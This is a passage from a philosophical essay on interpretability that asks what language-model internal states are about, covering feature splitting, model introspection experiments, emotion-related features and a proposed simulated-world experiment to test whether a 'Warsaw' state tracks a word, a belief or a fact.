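Researchers often treat feature splitting as a sign that they have not yet found a network's true features, but Williams and colleagues question whether there is a single true set. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells, and none of these is the only correct level of explanation. Williams and colleagues think researchers should likewise judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports explanation, prediction and control, and that the best choice may depend on the purpose. For example, one feature for San Francisco may be enough to steer a model towards the city, while eleven may be better for predicting what it will write about.

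This pluralism is a sensible response to splitting. The vector (3, 4) equals both sums in the earlier example, so there is no point in asking which is the true one. Similarly, a country can have correct maps at more than one scale.

But it doesn't follow that rival contents are equally correct. "References to coffee" and "the token 'coff'" differ in more than level of detail, because different predictions about funerals follow from them, and the first prediction is wrong. Truth and accepted opinion also differ in which cases count as errors. Pluralism about how to divide up the vehicles therefore does little to settle the dispute about content. It does suggest that the Warsaw state at layer 19 may not be the only vehicle worth testing, since a good experiment might need a smaller part of the vector or a pattern across several layers.

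### Asking the model

Another approach is to ask chatbots about their own states. Jack Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried to do this in a way that let him check the answers. He found a direction for a concept by comparing activation vectors from different prompts. He then added it to a model's vectors while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Sometimes the model answered yes and named the right concept, and the most successful model did so in about 20% of trials.

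Injection alone could make the concept's name more likely in any answer, so a correct name is not very impressive by itself. A report that something is unusual is more interesting if the model makes it before writing anything about the concept, because the model cannot then have inferred it from its own words.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiments on open models and found that the models could detect a change without reliable access to its content. If they are right, a model's self-reports may help show that an experimenter has disturbed a state, but they are a poor guide to what the state is about.

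Better access would not necessarily solve the problem. Even if a model reported a thought about Warsaw whenever the Warsaw state occurred, its use of the word "Warsaw" would not show whether the state was about the word or the city. People have a similar limitation. Burge's traveller, secretly moved to Twin Earth, cannot tell by introspection which of two liquids the word "water" refers to.

### States related to emotion

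People are especially tempted to rely on a model's self-report when a state seems to be about the model itself. One of the features that Ronge and colleagues examined in Llama 3.1 was labelled "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness". It was strongly active on words such as "grief" and "sorrow" and less active on related words such as "heart" and "aching". When they increased its activity and asked the model to continue "The best thing that ever happened to me was", the model wrote a sad story.

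Like any internal state that occurs alongside talk of suffering, this feature could be about a group of words, a character's feelings or the model's own condition. Although the sad story was in the first person, it does not support the last option over the others, because "me" in a story normally refers to the narrator.

Experiments could separate the first two by comparing the feature's activity on two texts. One is a dictionary entry for "grief", which contains the word but describes no one who is grieving. The other is a story about a widower who still lays two places for dinner, which describes grief without naming it. If the feature is active only on the story, it probably tracks a character's feelings. A scene with one cheerful and one miserable character would then show whether it tracks the feelings of whoever is speaking or acting.

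To show that a state represents the model's own condition, researchers would need to find one that stays the same when the characters change. They might look for a state that arises when a model repeatedly fails at a task, in text that describes no one's feelings, and that changes how the model approaches the next attempt. Even then, the state might represent how the assistant would feel, because a chatbot is trained to write as a particular assistant. On a teleosemantic theory, what the state represents would depend on why training kept it. States about characters clearly help a model predict stories, which would explain why training kept them. Any reason why training would keep states about the model itself is harder to identify. None of these results would show that the model feels anything.

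### An experiment on the Warsaw state

The Othello experiments worked because the researchers knew the true position at every move. An experiment on the Warsaw state could use a simulated world, where researchers would also know the facts, and include cases in which the word, the belief and the fact do not all match.

A program would keep a record of two hundred countries with their cities, parliaments and railways, and generate text about them. In half of the countries, most of the simulated writers would be wrong about the capital. Czechia's capital would be Prague, for instance, but most writers would say it was Brno. In the other half, including Poland, most writers would be right. Even where most writers were wrong, the real capital would affect the text, because parliamentary minutes and train timetables would follow the record. To separate the names from the cities themselves, every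 city would have two names, such as "Warsaw" and "Warszawa", and each text would use names from only one language. *MetaOthello* (2026) offers a precedent for this with a scrambled-token version of Othello, designed to test whether a model uses one internal board for two vocabularies.

Researchers would train a small model from scratch on this text. They would then look for a state that plays the role of the Warsaw state, using only countries where fact and belief agree, and limiting themselves to linear methods. Next they would copy this state from an English prompt about Poland's capital into prompts about a country where fact and belief differ, such as Czechia. The three contents predict different results:

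| What the state is about | In a Polish text, the model writes | "Where does the Czech parliament meet?" | "What do most people say the Czech capital is?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word | "Warsaw" | No consistent change | No consistent change |
| What people believe | "Warszawa" | No change | Changes to Warsaw |
| The city's actual status | "Warszawa" | Changes to Warsaw | No change |

Copying might also damage other information, so the researchers would check that answers about Czechia's rivers and railways stayed the same. They would repeat the experiment across several training runs and with different routes to the same answer, as in the test the championship model failed.

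Researchers could also test what fine-tuning adds. They could reward one copy of the model for answers that match the program's record, and another for answers that satisfy judges who share the common errors. If the state then followed the record in the first copy and the judges in the second, this would support the teleosemantic claim that training can determine content. If pre-training alone produced a state that followed the record, fine-tuning would matter less than Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument suggests.

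The experiment might instead show that a single state affects the answers about parliament and about popular belief equally, perhaps because the model stores one capital for each country and corrects it later. It would then be reasonable to say that the state's content is indeterminate between the two, at least in that model. Even a clear result in a small simulated world would not settle what happens in a large model trained on the internet, for which nobody has a complete record of the facts.

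Even the clearest result in favor of the city would leave another interpretation open. The model learns about the simulated capital only through minutes and timetables, so its state might be about what official documents imply rather than where the capital is. Researchers could add documents with errors and see whether the model uses other evidence to correct them. But a fact that leaves no trace in any text cannot affect a model that learns only from text, so no experiment on such a model could distinguish a state about the fact from a state about everything the texts jointly imply about it. Philosophers would also disagree about how to describe a success. Egan could call the city the most useful gloss on the state, and Hutto and Myin could say that the state is directed at the city without representing it.
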